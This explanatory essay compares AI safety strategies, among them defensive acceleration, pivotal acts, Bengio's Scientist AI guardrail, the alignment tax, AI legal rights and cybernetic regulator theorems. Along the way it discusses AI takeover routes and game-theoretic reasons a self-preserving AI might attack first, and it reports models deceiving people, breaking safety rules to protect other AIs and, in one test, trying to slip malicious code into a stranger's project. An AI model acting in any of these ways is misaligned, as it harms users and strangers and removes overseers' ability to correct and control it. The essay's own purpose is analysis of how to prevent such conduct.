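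Defensive tools differ in how much they help attackers. A thief gains nothing from his victim having a security key, and a city's emergency food store is no use as a weapon. But a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first. The case for defensive acceleration is strongest for tools that are nearly useless to an attacker, such as respirators and systems that clean indoor air.

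All this assumes that the attacker is roughly as capable as the defender, but a misaligned AI might be much more capable. Buterin lists three ways an AI could take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague and persuading people. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the AI would have about an 88% chance of succeeding by at least one. If better defences cut the chances for hacking and plague to 5% each, the total would fall only to about 55%, because persuasion would still have a 50% chance of working. Cutting all three to 5% would bring the total down to about 14%. Progress in the easier fields is therefore worth much less if persuasion remains as hard to defend against as Dai fears.

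A more capable system might also find a route that isn't on the list. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be easy to make, but that nobody yet knows how to make. He considers defensive acceleration a good start, but not enough if such recipes exist. Defenders could use their own capable AI to look for these dangers, but they would need to trust it, which depends on progress in alignment.

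People's views of resilience therefore depend heavily on what they expect AI to become. *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as holding that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Conversely, a society that prepared only for human attackers could be helpless against a hostile AI system far more capable than those attackers.

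### Protecting oneself and acting for everyone

Some people have concluded that defence must include stopping others from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that one careful developer would not be enough, because a careless one would soon build an equally powerful system. He thought somebody would have to use the first controllable AI for a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to prevent this. He gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, though he did not propose it as a plan.

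Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, criticised this thinking in 2022. He argued that a company that intends to disable everyone else's computers threatens them long before it can carry out its plan. This gives rivals a reason to race and governments a reason to seize the company. Its own staff may also stop trusting one another, since whoever controlled the AI would hold enormous power. Critch accepted that the world might need a change as large as the one Yudkowsky had in mind, but he wanted many institutions to bring it about by legitimate means.

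Yudkowsky and Critch differ mainly over whether the rest of the world would respond in time. Yudkowsky thought it would not, and if he was right, Critch's legitimate process might finish too late. But the objection about rivals holds either way, because a plan for a pivotal act makes cooperation less likely even if nobody carries it out. Yudkowsky has since called for an international halt, which is a mirroring strategy and depends on agreement.

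A pivotal act fits the bare definition of unilateral defence, since one actor could carry it out without anyone's consent. It differs from a better lock because it interferes with other people's property and imposes the result on everyone. That makes mistakes far more serious, for a reason Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten actors could each carry out a harmful act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 40%.

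If nobody can act until two of the ten actors favour acting, the chance of a mistake falls from 40% to about 9%. This safeguard would be weaker if the actors shared the same errors, perhaps because they had all read the same flawed study.

The same arithmetic counts against plans that need unanimous consent. If each of ten governments has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, and any one can block it, the treaty fails about 40% of the time. Requiring broad but not unanimous support reduces both dangers.

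Self-protection mostly avoids the curse. If ten hospitals each have a 5% chance of buying a useless air filter, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. But a hospital that does so wastes its own money, and patients at the others are no worse off. The other hospitals can also learn from the mistake. When the harm from an error falls on whoever makes it, there is much less reason to ask everyone else for permission.

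Some forms of self-protection do affect other people, and Nitze's missile shield was one of them. A country with a good shield might feel safe enough to strike first, so its rival has reason to fear even a purely defensive system. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's 1985 speech includes a private record in which Kenneth Dam, then deputy secretary of state, noted the Soviet argument that Moscow would have to build more missiles if the shield went ahead. Nitze did not want the United States to shift towards defence alone, and according to Arms Control Wonk (2010) the shift was to be "a cooperative endeavor with the Soviets". A hospital can secure its computers without asking its neighbours because doing so gives them no such reason for alarm.

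## The case for removing the source of the problem

Better locks and air filters leave the burglar and the virus as they were. A removal strategy aims to make such defences unnecessary.

### Solving a problem and dissolving it

In *Discontinuous Improvement*, the management theorist Russell Ackoff (2005) called removing the source of a problem "dissolving" it. In his terms, solving a problem changes the effects of its causes, while dissolving it eliminates the causes and, with them, the effects. He wrote in *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, an essay in The Systems Thinker, that the best thing anyone can do with a problem is to dissolve it by redesigning whatever has the problem, or its surroundings.

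In one of his examples of a badly designed incentive, a company pays its salespeople a share of the price of each sale rather than of the profit, which encourages them to sell too cheaply. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 to make and a salesperson on 5% commission sells it for $9,500. The salesperson earns $475 and the company loses $975. A manager could solve this problem by checking every discount. Paying commission on profit would dissolve it, because the salesperson would no longer gain from selling at a loss.

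Ackoff also observed that people treat a headache by putting a pill in the stomach rather than operating on the brain. The pill only relieves the pain, but the example shows that the best place to act may be away from where the trouble appears. His preference for dissolving problems goes too far if it ignores the redesign's drawbacks. A company could also end bad discounts by dismissing its sales staff, but it would lose the people who sell its products.

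### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build models without agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst dangers come from agency. An agent is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off, so it may resist its operators without any ill will towards them.

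They think present training methods encourage this in two ways. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Developers then reward them for results, or for answers that people like, which can teach them to flatter and deceive. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this did not seem to help with the user's task.

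Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. His non-profit, LawZero, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the power to act, and hopes to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two. The 2025 paper compares such a system to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

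The original design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part relies on a single theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody asks whether mixing two chemicals will cause an explosion. One theory has a 90% probability and gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion. A rival theory has a 10% probability and gives a 20% chance. The more probable theory alone would give an answer of 0.1%, but weighting each theory by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%.

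This caution matters because Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent that planned to mix the chemicals would have to submit the plan first. The guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the plan if the probability exceeded a limit people had set. With a limit of 1%, it would block this plan, but a guardrail that relied only on the better theory would allow it.

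The agent would still have goals, perhaps bad ones. Used this way, Scientist AI is a form of oversight, and so partly a mirroring strategy. It removes the source of the problem only from the overseer, which should have no reason to lie or cover for the agent.

### Why its designers expect it to stay honest

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of how to train such a system. The first step is to relabel the training data. A novel might contain the sentence "A machine must never let itself be switched off." The relabelled data would record that a certain author wrote this in a certain year and leave open whether it is true. The system should then learn to explain why people write such things without adopting their aims.

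A component called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns a probability to each step, and a person who doubts the answer can inspect the steps.

The most important rule is that developers must never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after they released its predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, and so come true. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after release, they might end up with one whose forecasts cause failures. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on a fixed set of data, and call the rule "consequence invariance". The Predictor can still forecast the effects of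 its own answers, but training never rewards it for causing them.

Separate program code, which people can inspect, handles any actions and decides whether to release an answer. It queries the Predictor for the odds of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. If releasing the answer would multiply the odds by more than a set factor, the code withholds it. With a limit of 2, the code would withhold an answer that raised the odds of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but release one that raised them by a tenth.

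Fifty answers that each raised the odds by only a tenth could together multiply them by 117, to about 1 in 85. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit on the risk from all the answers together. It assumes, without proof, that the guardrail would keep even a perfectly honest Predictor within that limit.

The paper then argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To cause great harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger on many related questions. If a harmful plan needed 20 false reassurances, and a random Predictor had an independent 10% chance of giving each one, the chance of it giving all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

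The formal version groups together Predictors that score about equally well on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million.

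The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder. Errors are often related, so one misunderstanding of chemistry could produce all 20 false reassurances. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards danger, but they haven't measured it. They also say what relabelling the data must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for doing it.

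LawZero's progress since 2025 has been mostly in theory, staff and money. It had about 25 researchers in mid-2026, and LawZero (2026) gave a target of about 70 by the end of the year. In July it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. In September, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. The leading companies will have built more capable agents by then, and a guardrail that understands less than the agent it checks may fail to detect that the agent's plan is harmful.

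### Danger without goals

Removing a model's goals may leave much of the danger in place. People have long disagreed about this in debates over "tool AI", meaning systems that only do what a user asks. Suppose an engineer asks a very capable system for the cheapest way to make a pesticide, and the best answer is also an easy way to make a nerve agent. The system has no bad intention and answers correctly. The engineer, who never thinks to ask about weapons, publishes the method.

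A guardrail could catch this if someone had set it to check for that kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that withstood determined efforts to get around it would arguably solve alignment on its own, but they think a guardrail can work with a less perfect one. Their analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false for a doctor with a dying patient.

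Scientist AI would remove the danger that a model pursues goals of its own, but people could still use it to pursue harmful goals. Somebody could ask the system for the next step in building a weapon, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The 2025 paper describes this loop and acknowledges that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

Companies may not want to build an AI that only predicts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says this design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, a developer that sold only predictions would give up the many customers who pay for agents that write software or run errands. If it put a guardrail on its agents instead, it would have to pay for every check.

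### Making safety cheap enough to choose

The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost speed or lost capability that a developer accepts by building the safer system. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the maximum tax, where a safe system would be useless.

*Current work in AI alignment*, a 2020 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, discusses ways to deal with the alignment tax. According to the summary of his view in the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, one approach is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

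Suppose a precaution brings a developer a private benefit of 3, perhaps through fewer lawsuits and more trusting customers, but costs 5. The developer would lose 2 by taking it, and so would take it only if somebody imposed a rule with a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it. If researchers reduce the cost to 2, the developer gains 1 by taking the precaution, so the technical work has removed the need to coordinate through a rule.

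Making safety less of a disadvantage could also end the race between the two developers who each gained a point by racing, whatever the other did. Suppose a new technique adds 1.5 points to the score of any developer that takes care. A developer now scores 4.5 by taking care and 4 by racing if its rival is careful, or 1.5 and 1 if its rival races. Since taking care scores higher in both cases, both developers will do it without an agreement or a fine.

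Work on reducing the tax is unusually easy to start because a laboratory can look for a cheaper technique without asking its rivals. The rivals will copy the technique if it saves them money.

However, a developer's private benefit leaves out most of the harm a disaster would do to other people. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer 60 and everyone else 940. A first precaution costs 2 and lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. It is worth 5% of 60, or 3, to the developer, who buys it. A second precaution also costs 2 and lowers the chance from 5% to 2.5%. It is worth only 1.5 to the developer, who skips it, but 25 to the world as a whole.

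The developer would choose the second precaution voluntarily only if researchers brought its cost below 1.5. A third precaution that halved the risk again would have to cost less than 0.75. As the risk falls, each further precaution has to cost less than the last, even when its benefit to society would still far exceed its cost.

Developers also differ in how much they gain from safety. Suppose ten of them would gain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 from the same precaution. If it cost 5.5, five would take it, and if it cost 2.5, eight would. The remaining two may be the most dangerous, since a developer that doesn't believe in a risk sees little benefit in reducing it.

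Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that global coordination is the only solution to a race of this kind. That is too strong if the tax can fall far enough, because the developers would then no longer be in the same game. But they also hoped that safer ways to get the benefits of AI would make coordination easier, and the figures support this. A rule that required the second precaution would leave the developer only 0.5 worse off. If the tax were still 5, the rule would leave the developer 3.5 worse off, giving it far more reason to lobby against the rule.

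### Giving an AI a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how, if alignment fails, people could live with an AI that has different goals. They model the two sides as players in a game, each choosing whether to try to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They argue that under current law this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, even though a conflict would do great harm to both.

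People have a reason to attack because the AI might act against them. They can lawfully switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, which builds on the article, describes each side as rationally expecting aggression from the other.

A promise of peace would do little to change this. *Beyond Control*, an essay about the article, asks why people would keep such a promise once it became costly, and notes that a slight shift in the balance of power could bring the conflict back. According to a summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety* from the Institute for Law & AI, a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one people grant to some animals, would also have little effect, because it gives neither side anything to lose by attacking.

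Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems some of the rights companies have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a week's work, keep the payment, and sue if the customer refused to pay. Each deal would be small, so neither side would risk much on it. And since the deals would continue, a side that destroyed its trading partner would lose all the later ones.

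To illustrate the change with the racing developers' scores, suppose trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side, with a 90% chance each year that it continues into the next. Its expected total value to each side is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 5.

| What happens | Scores without trade | Scores with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3 each | 8 each |
| One side attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
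| Both sides attack | 1 each | 1 each |

With trade, attacking a peaceful partner loses the attacker 4 points instead of gaining it 1. This depends on the prospect of a long relationship. If trade could last only a year, peace would be worth 3.5 points and an attack would still be worth more.

If one side is certain the other will attack, it still does better by attacking, since it scores 1 instead of 0. But holding back no longer requires much trust. If *p* is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, holding back earns 8*p* on average and attacking earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 20%, so trade removes much of the motive for conflict without changing what the AI wants.

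The main difficulty with making a deal with a self-preserving AI is that one side may become far stronger than the other. Bengio and colleagues argue that bargains last when neither party can be sure of winning a fight, as between two countries with nuclear weapons. A predator also has to leave some of its prey alive. The researchers think advanced AI is more like an invasive species, which displaces native species and doesn't need them. Companies design AI to do work that people now do, so a self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal only until it could take over.

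Suppose peace with trade is worth 8 to the AI, victory is worth 20 and defeat 0. The AI then does better by attacking if its chance of winning is above 40%. If robots later replace the human work it had been buying, peace may be worth only 3, and that threshold falls to 15%. Progress in AI and robotics could therefore raise the AI's chance of winning while lowering the threshold for attack.

An AI has little reason to hire a person if it can run another copy of itself for less than it costs to feed one, even though a stronger party can gain from trade with a weaker one. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still keep the secretary, because an hour spent typing is an hour away from surgery and she can't copy herself to do both.

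If people expect an AI to become too powerful to defeat, they have a reason to attack while they can still win, and the AI has a reason to act before they do. Expecting a later imbalance of power can therefore ruin a bargain that both sides would keep today. Giving the AI property rights might bring that imbalance sooner, because an AI that can keep its earnings can spend them on more computers.

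## Does the cause of a problem determine its cure?

People who argue from root causes expect a good fix to correspond in some way to what went wrong. The strongest theoretical support comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things stay steady when disturbed. Several of its theorems show that a successful response has to match the disturbance, though "match" means something narrower there than in arguments about AI.

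### Why a varied threat may need varied responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented his law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states something can take. Ashby imagined a disturbance, a regulator that sees it and chooses a response, and an outcome that depends on both. He wanted to know how far the regulator could reduce the variety of the outcomes.

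Suppose the temperature outside a thin-walled hut is always 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25°C. A heater in the hut warms the air by 5 degrees when it is on. The owner wants the hut to have as few different temperatures as possible over the year.

| Outside | Inside, heater off | Inside, heater on | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0°C | 5°C | On, giving 5°C |
| 5°C | 5°C | 10°C | Off, giving 5°C |
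| 10°C | 10°C | 15°C | On, giving 15°C |
| 15°C | 15°C | 20°C | Off, giving 15°C |
| 20°C | 20°C | 25°C | On, giving 25°C |
| 25°C | 25°C | 30°C | Off, giving 25°C |

The owner ends up with three indoor temperatures, the fewest any rule could give. On any one setting, each kind of day produces a different indoor temperature, so two settings can produce the same temperature on at most two kinds of day. Six kinds of day therefore result in at least three indoor temperatures. A heater with six settings, adding 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 5, could keep the hut at 25°C all year.

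If no single response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of outcomes. Ashby summed this up as "variety can destroy variety". The law is a fact about how the entries in a table can be arranged and, as Ashby pointed out, does not depend on experiment, so no new invention will change it.

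The law gives some support to using many kinds of oversight. If a model could misbehave in six ways and each needed a different response, an overseer with only two responses could not deal with four of them.

But the law only sets a minimum number of responses, and a system can have enough responses without having the right ones. Neither heater setting will keep the hut at 18°C if that is what the owner wants. A response also doesn't have to resemble the disturbance or act on its cause, since the heater makes the hut's temperature steadier without changing the weather.

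### Does a good regulator need a model?

Ashby later made a bolder claim with Roger Conant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) judged a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes, which is zero when the outcome never varies and rises as outcomes become less predictable. They proved that among the regulators with the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. They count this pairing of states with responses as a model of the system.

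To see why the theorem holds, suppose the hut's owner is inconsistent when it is 5°C outside, and turns the heater on only on some of those days. The hut is then sometimes at 5°C and sometimes at 10°C. Over the whole year, one of these temperatures must be at least as common as the other. If the owner always chose the setting that gives the more common temperature, the hut's temperature would be more predictable, so the inconsistent rule can't have been the best. A best regulator can vary its response to the same conditions only where the variation doesn't affect the outcome, and a simpler regulator would leave that variation out.

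This is a very modest model. The owner's list has six entries and requires no understanding of the weather. Even a regulator that always does the same thing has a fixed list of responses. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that a needlessly complicated regulator could do as well without being a model.

Conant and Ashby also make an argument that bears more directly on root causes. A regulator can correct an error after it occurs, or detect what is about to cause one and act first. A cow does both. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. But if somebody blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby considered correction after the event inferior because it starts only once there is an error, so it can never be perfect.

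That is a good reason to learn about causes, so it supports interpretability, which might reveal a dangerous plan before a model carries it out. It is a much weaker reason to act on causes. The cow detects the wind and responds by making heat, which doesn't affect the wind. A developer who found signs in a model's internal activity that it planned to escape could likewise respond by unplugging a network cable.

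### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them.

Suppose cold weather lowers a room's temperature by 10 degrees, and the heater's controller measures only how far the room is below its target. A simple controller supplies 4 degrees of heating for every degree of shortfall. The room settles 2 degrees below the target, where the heater supplies 8 degrees. The room can't reach the target, because the heater would switch off if the shortfall disappeared. A more sensitive controller of this kind would leave a smaller shortfall but would never eliminate it.

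An integrator deals with this by keeping a running total. Each hour, it adds half the current shortfall to the heating it already supplies. The heating rises from zero to 5 degrees, then 7.5, then 8.75, while the shortfall falls from 10 degrees to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. As the shortfall approaches zero, there is less and less to add, and the heating settles at 10 degrees. With no shortfall, the integrator holds the heating constant, just as the heat loss is constant. In that sense it contains a model of a constant disturbance. Unless somebody knows the size of the loss in advance, a simple controller of this kind needs an integrator to cancel it exactly.

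The match has to be quite specific. If the weather takes away one more degree each hour than the hour before, the same controller settles 2 degrees below its target, because it contains a model of a constant loss and this loss is growing. Adding a second integrator, which keeps a running total of the first one's output, can remove the remaining error.

This is the best formal support for matching a response to a problem, but it depends on strict conditions. Ruffini explains that the classic result covers linear systems (where doubling all the inputs doubles the output) whose rules don't change over time. More complicated systems need further assumptions, and no equally general result covers all of them.

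In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examine a version that doesn't require linearity, and find one of its standard assumptions hard to justify. Another assumption, that nothing the controller does can affect the environment, matters more for AI. This is reasonable for a heater, since central heating doesn't change the weather, but it poorly describes a hacker who studies each new defence, or a model that learns during training what its overseers punish.

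### Doorstops and shells

Some systems do their job with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the 1970 proof doesn't establish all that its title claims, because it covers only the simplest of the best regulators. They prove a result for every good regulator by redefining what it means to have a model.

If a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C, an observer can list, for each internal state of the thermostat, the states of the room that may accompany it while the whole system stays within those limits. The observer can then treat each list as what the thermostat "believes" about the room. Virgo and colleagues show that, for any successful regulator, beliefs defined this way always change consistently with what the regulator senses. An observer can therefore interpret the regulator as having a model,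 although another observer might reasonably choose a different interpretation.

The model may be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, so its list never changes. Its only "belief" is that the door is, and will remain, somewhere acceptable. A detective's list changes as clues rule out suspects. The theorem covers both kinds of model, so it gives a designer no reason to choose one that updates where a fixed one would work. Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues don't think their own theorem supports that advice.

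Ashby discussed passive defences in 1956, such as a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. He contrasted this with a fencer who wears no armour, watches his opponent closely and parries each thrust. Ashby regarded both as ways to keep disturbances from reaching whatever has to stay safe.

His law allows for shells because it holds only under a condition that shells break. Suppose the owner of the hut builds thick walls. With the heater off, the hut is now at 10°C when the temperature outside is 0, 5 or 10, and at 15°C when it is 15, 20 or 25. The old heater can keep this hut at 15°C all year if the owner turns it on whenever it is 10°C or colder outside.

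Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If each outcome can occur up to *k* times for the same response, the minimum number of outcomes falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). Here the minimum is 6 ÷ (3 × 2), or one. With thin walls, the owner would have needed six heater settings instead of two to get the same result.

The theorems therefore support matching when a defender has to respond separately to each threat, but they don't show that matching is better than armour. A sealed test environment is like armour, which may be useless against a blow its builder didn't expect. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is more like a fencer. Ashby noted that the higher organisms rely mostly on skilled defence, which can be as complex and mobile as the attack.

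### How injury researchers choose a remedy

Road safety is useful for comparing these approaches because fatal crashes have an obvious leading cause. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) reported that half to three quarters of drivers who apparently caused the crashes that killed them had been drinking. The strategy that mirrors this cause is to stop people from drinking and driving.

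Susan Baker, a public health researcher, and William Haddon, a physician who had led the US government's road safety agency, accepted that alcohol was an important contributing factor, but wrote that the relative importance of such factors should not decide which countermeasures to use. They gave priority to whatever would reduce injuries most. An airbag or a well-designed guardrail can save a driver who is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, and can also help after a burst tyre or on an icy road.

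Suppose, with invented figures, that alcohol contributes to 600 of 1,000 road deaths. A campaign against drunk driving that prevents 5% of those 600 deaths saves 30 people. Airbags that prevent 20% of all 1,000 deaths save 200. The campaign would have to prevent a third of the alcohol-related deaths to do as well. A cause's share of the deaths limits how many lives people can save by removing it, but the number they save also depends on how much of the cause they can remove.

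Haddon still considered causes, but he looked for one that all injuries of a given type share. Drink, ice or a burst tyre can start a crash, but every crash injures people by transferring more mechanical energy to their bodies than they can withstand. Earlier research had given him reason to think that safer surroundings could prevent many deaths. For example, John Stapp had strapped himself in and slowed from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury.

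In a 1973 paper, Haddon listed ten strategies for preventing harm from energy. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, explain that the first is a removal strategy: not producing the energy at all, for example, by not making a dangerous product. The fifth is to keep people and the energy apart in space or time, as pavements and traffic lights do. Other strategies slow the release of energy, put a barrier in its way or make people harder to injure. Treating osteoporosis, for example, makes an older woman less likely to break a bone when she falls.

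Baker and Haddon also divided an injury into the periods before, during and after the event. A road sign that bends when a car hits it doesn't prevent the crash, but it can save the driver's life, and so can a fast ambulance. The same approach suggests several ways to intervene in the AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. Researchers could try to reduce the model's tendency to do this, restrict its internet access, help the maintainer spot bad code, or make the damage easier to undo. An explanation of why the model misbehaved would help mainly with the first of these.

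When they had a choice, Baker and Haddon preferred passive protection, which works without any action by the people it protects. Purifying a city's water supply is passive, whereas telling people to boil their own water is active because it relies on them to do it. A household that remembers to boil its water on 90% of days, with each day independent of the others, has only about a 4% chance of remembering every day for a month.

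Their evidence on seat belts was discouraging for active protection. In an American community with two television cables, researchers showed professional messages about seat belts to viewers on one cable but not the other. The messages did not change how many people wore belts, and showing them nationally would have cost about $7 million. Carmakers fitted 1972 models with a buzzer and a warning light, which also had no substantial effect. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had completed a sequence involving their belts. Early results suggested that about half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in other cars. Seat-belt laws have since raised use well above half in many countries, so active protection can succeed if somebody enforces it.

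Runyan and Baker still thought in 2009 that passive measures were more likely to succeed, because they don't rely on people's knowledge or willpower. The staff who closed their phishing lessons within ten seconds show the problem with relying on either. But somebody has to operate a passive measure. If the engineers at a waterworks make a serious mistake, every household in the city drinks bad water on the same day, whereas households that boil their own water tend to forget on different days.

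Crash prevention is also a limited guide to stopping attackers. The physics of a crash doesn't change from year to year, whereas attackers look for gaps in a defense. Baker and Haddon's advice about choosing countermeasures applies to both, but a countermeasure may become less effective against attackers once they know about it, so one that worked well last year may need testing again.

### Do people match from habit?

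If a problem's cause is often a poor guide to its cure, people may be relying on it out of habit. Psychologists have studied this tendency in several settings, none involving AI.

Mental health is the most relevant example because the research includes experts. *Psychotherapists' views on triggering factors for psychological disorders* summarises research in which therapists divided disorders into those with biological causes and those with social or psychological ones. Therapists' beliefs about the causes of a disorder influence how they treat it.

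Lay people make a similar connection. In a study of 278 American adults, learning that a hypothetical case of depression had a biological cause reduced their confidence in psychotherapy. Confidence fell further among those who believed that mental activity affects the mind more than the brain, or that biological processes are harder to control, but this correlation doesn't show that those beliefs caused the larger drop. People also expect drugs to be less effective for a disorder with social or psychological causes.

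In this case, matching the treatment to the cause seems to lead people away from a good one. A biological cause doesn't rule out psychological treatment, and specialists often consider a combination of drugs and psychotherapy the best option, whatever started the illness.

Other experiments have tested whether a single word in the description of a problem can change the remedy people choose. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky began with literal cases. They asked 28 people what to do about either a virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one. Everyone asked about the virus wanted to investigate its source and prevent it from spreading. Everyone asked about the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it.

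The psychologists then used the same words as metaphors for crime. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) gave 939 Americans a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. The report described crime as either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city and was otherwise identical. Participants then chose among four or five policies. A policy that emphasised enforcement, such as longer prison sentences, was the first choice of 42% of those who read about a beast and 31% of those who read about a virus.

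The word seemed to influence people without their noticing. When the researchers asked one group which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% included the metaphor. In the other two groups, people who couldn't remember the word were affected as much as those who could. The 11-point difference is fairly small, though. Political party mattered about twice as much, with 55% of Republicans putting an enforcement policy first, compared with 32% of Democrats.

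A Dutch team then failed to find the effect in four experiments. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. The team added a version that called crime just "a problem". They also rewrote some of the reports to remove phrases that might have reinforced the metaphor, such as the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened".

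Each participant's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem. These differences are tiny, and the beast's score was the lowest, the opposite of what the original theory predicts. The first three experiments are less informative because each had only about a 27–28% chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had enough participants for a good chance of detecting one.

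Steen and colleagues found that people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word the report used. In the Dutch experiment, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44. However, the question before the report was about the country's ten largest cities and the one after it was about the city in the report, so some of the change may have been a sensible response to learning that crime there was rising quickly.

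The disagreement was partly about how to classify neighbourhood watch schemes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked people to rate policies from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighbourhood watch scored 37 in 2014, down from about 59 in their earlier survey. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they also found a metaphor effect in the data from the largest Dutch-led experiment.

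Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results can make an effect appear by chance, although the new ratings gave the researchers a reason to do it. They also ran two new experiments, with 526 and 521 participants, and reported the effect in both. The second is more persuasive because it offered only two policies, more street patrols or better education, so the question of how to classify neighbourhood watch didn't arise.

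Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, asked 115 people to suggest their own solutions. Those who read about a beast proposed enforcement more often, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the predicted direction 3.4% of the time. But this analysis left out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When Christmann and Göhring included them, as the original researchers had, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A single word may influence people's choices a little, but the evidence doesn't support a large or dependable effect.

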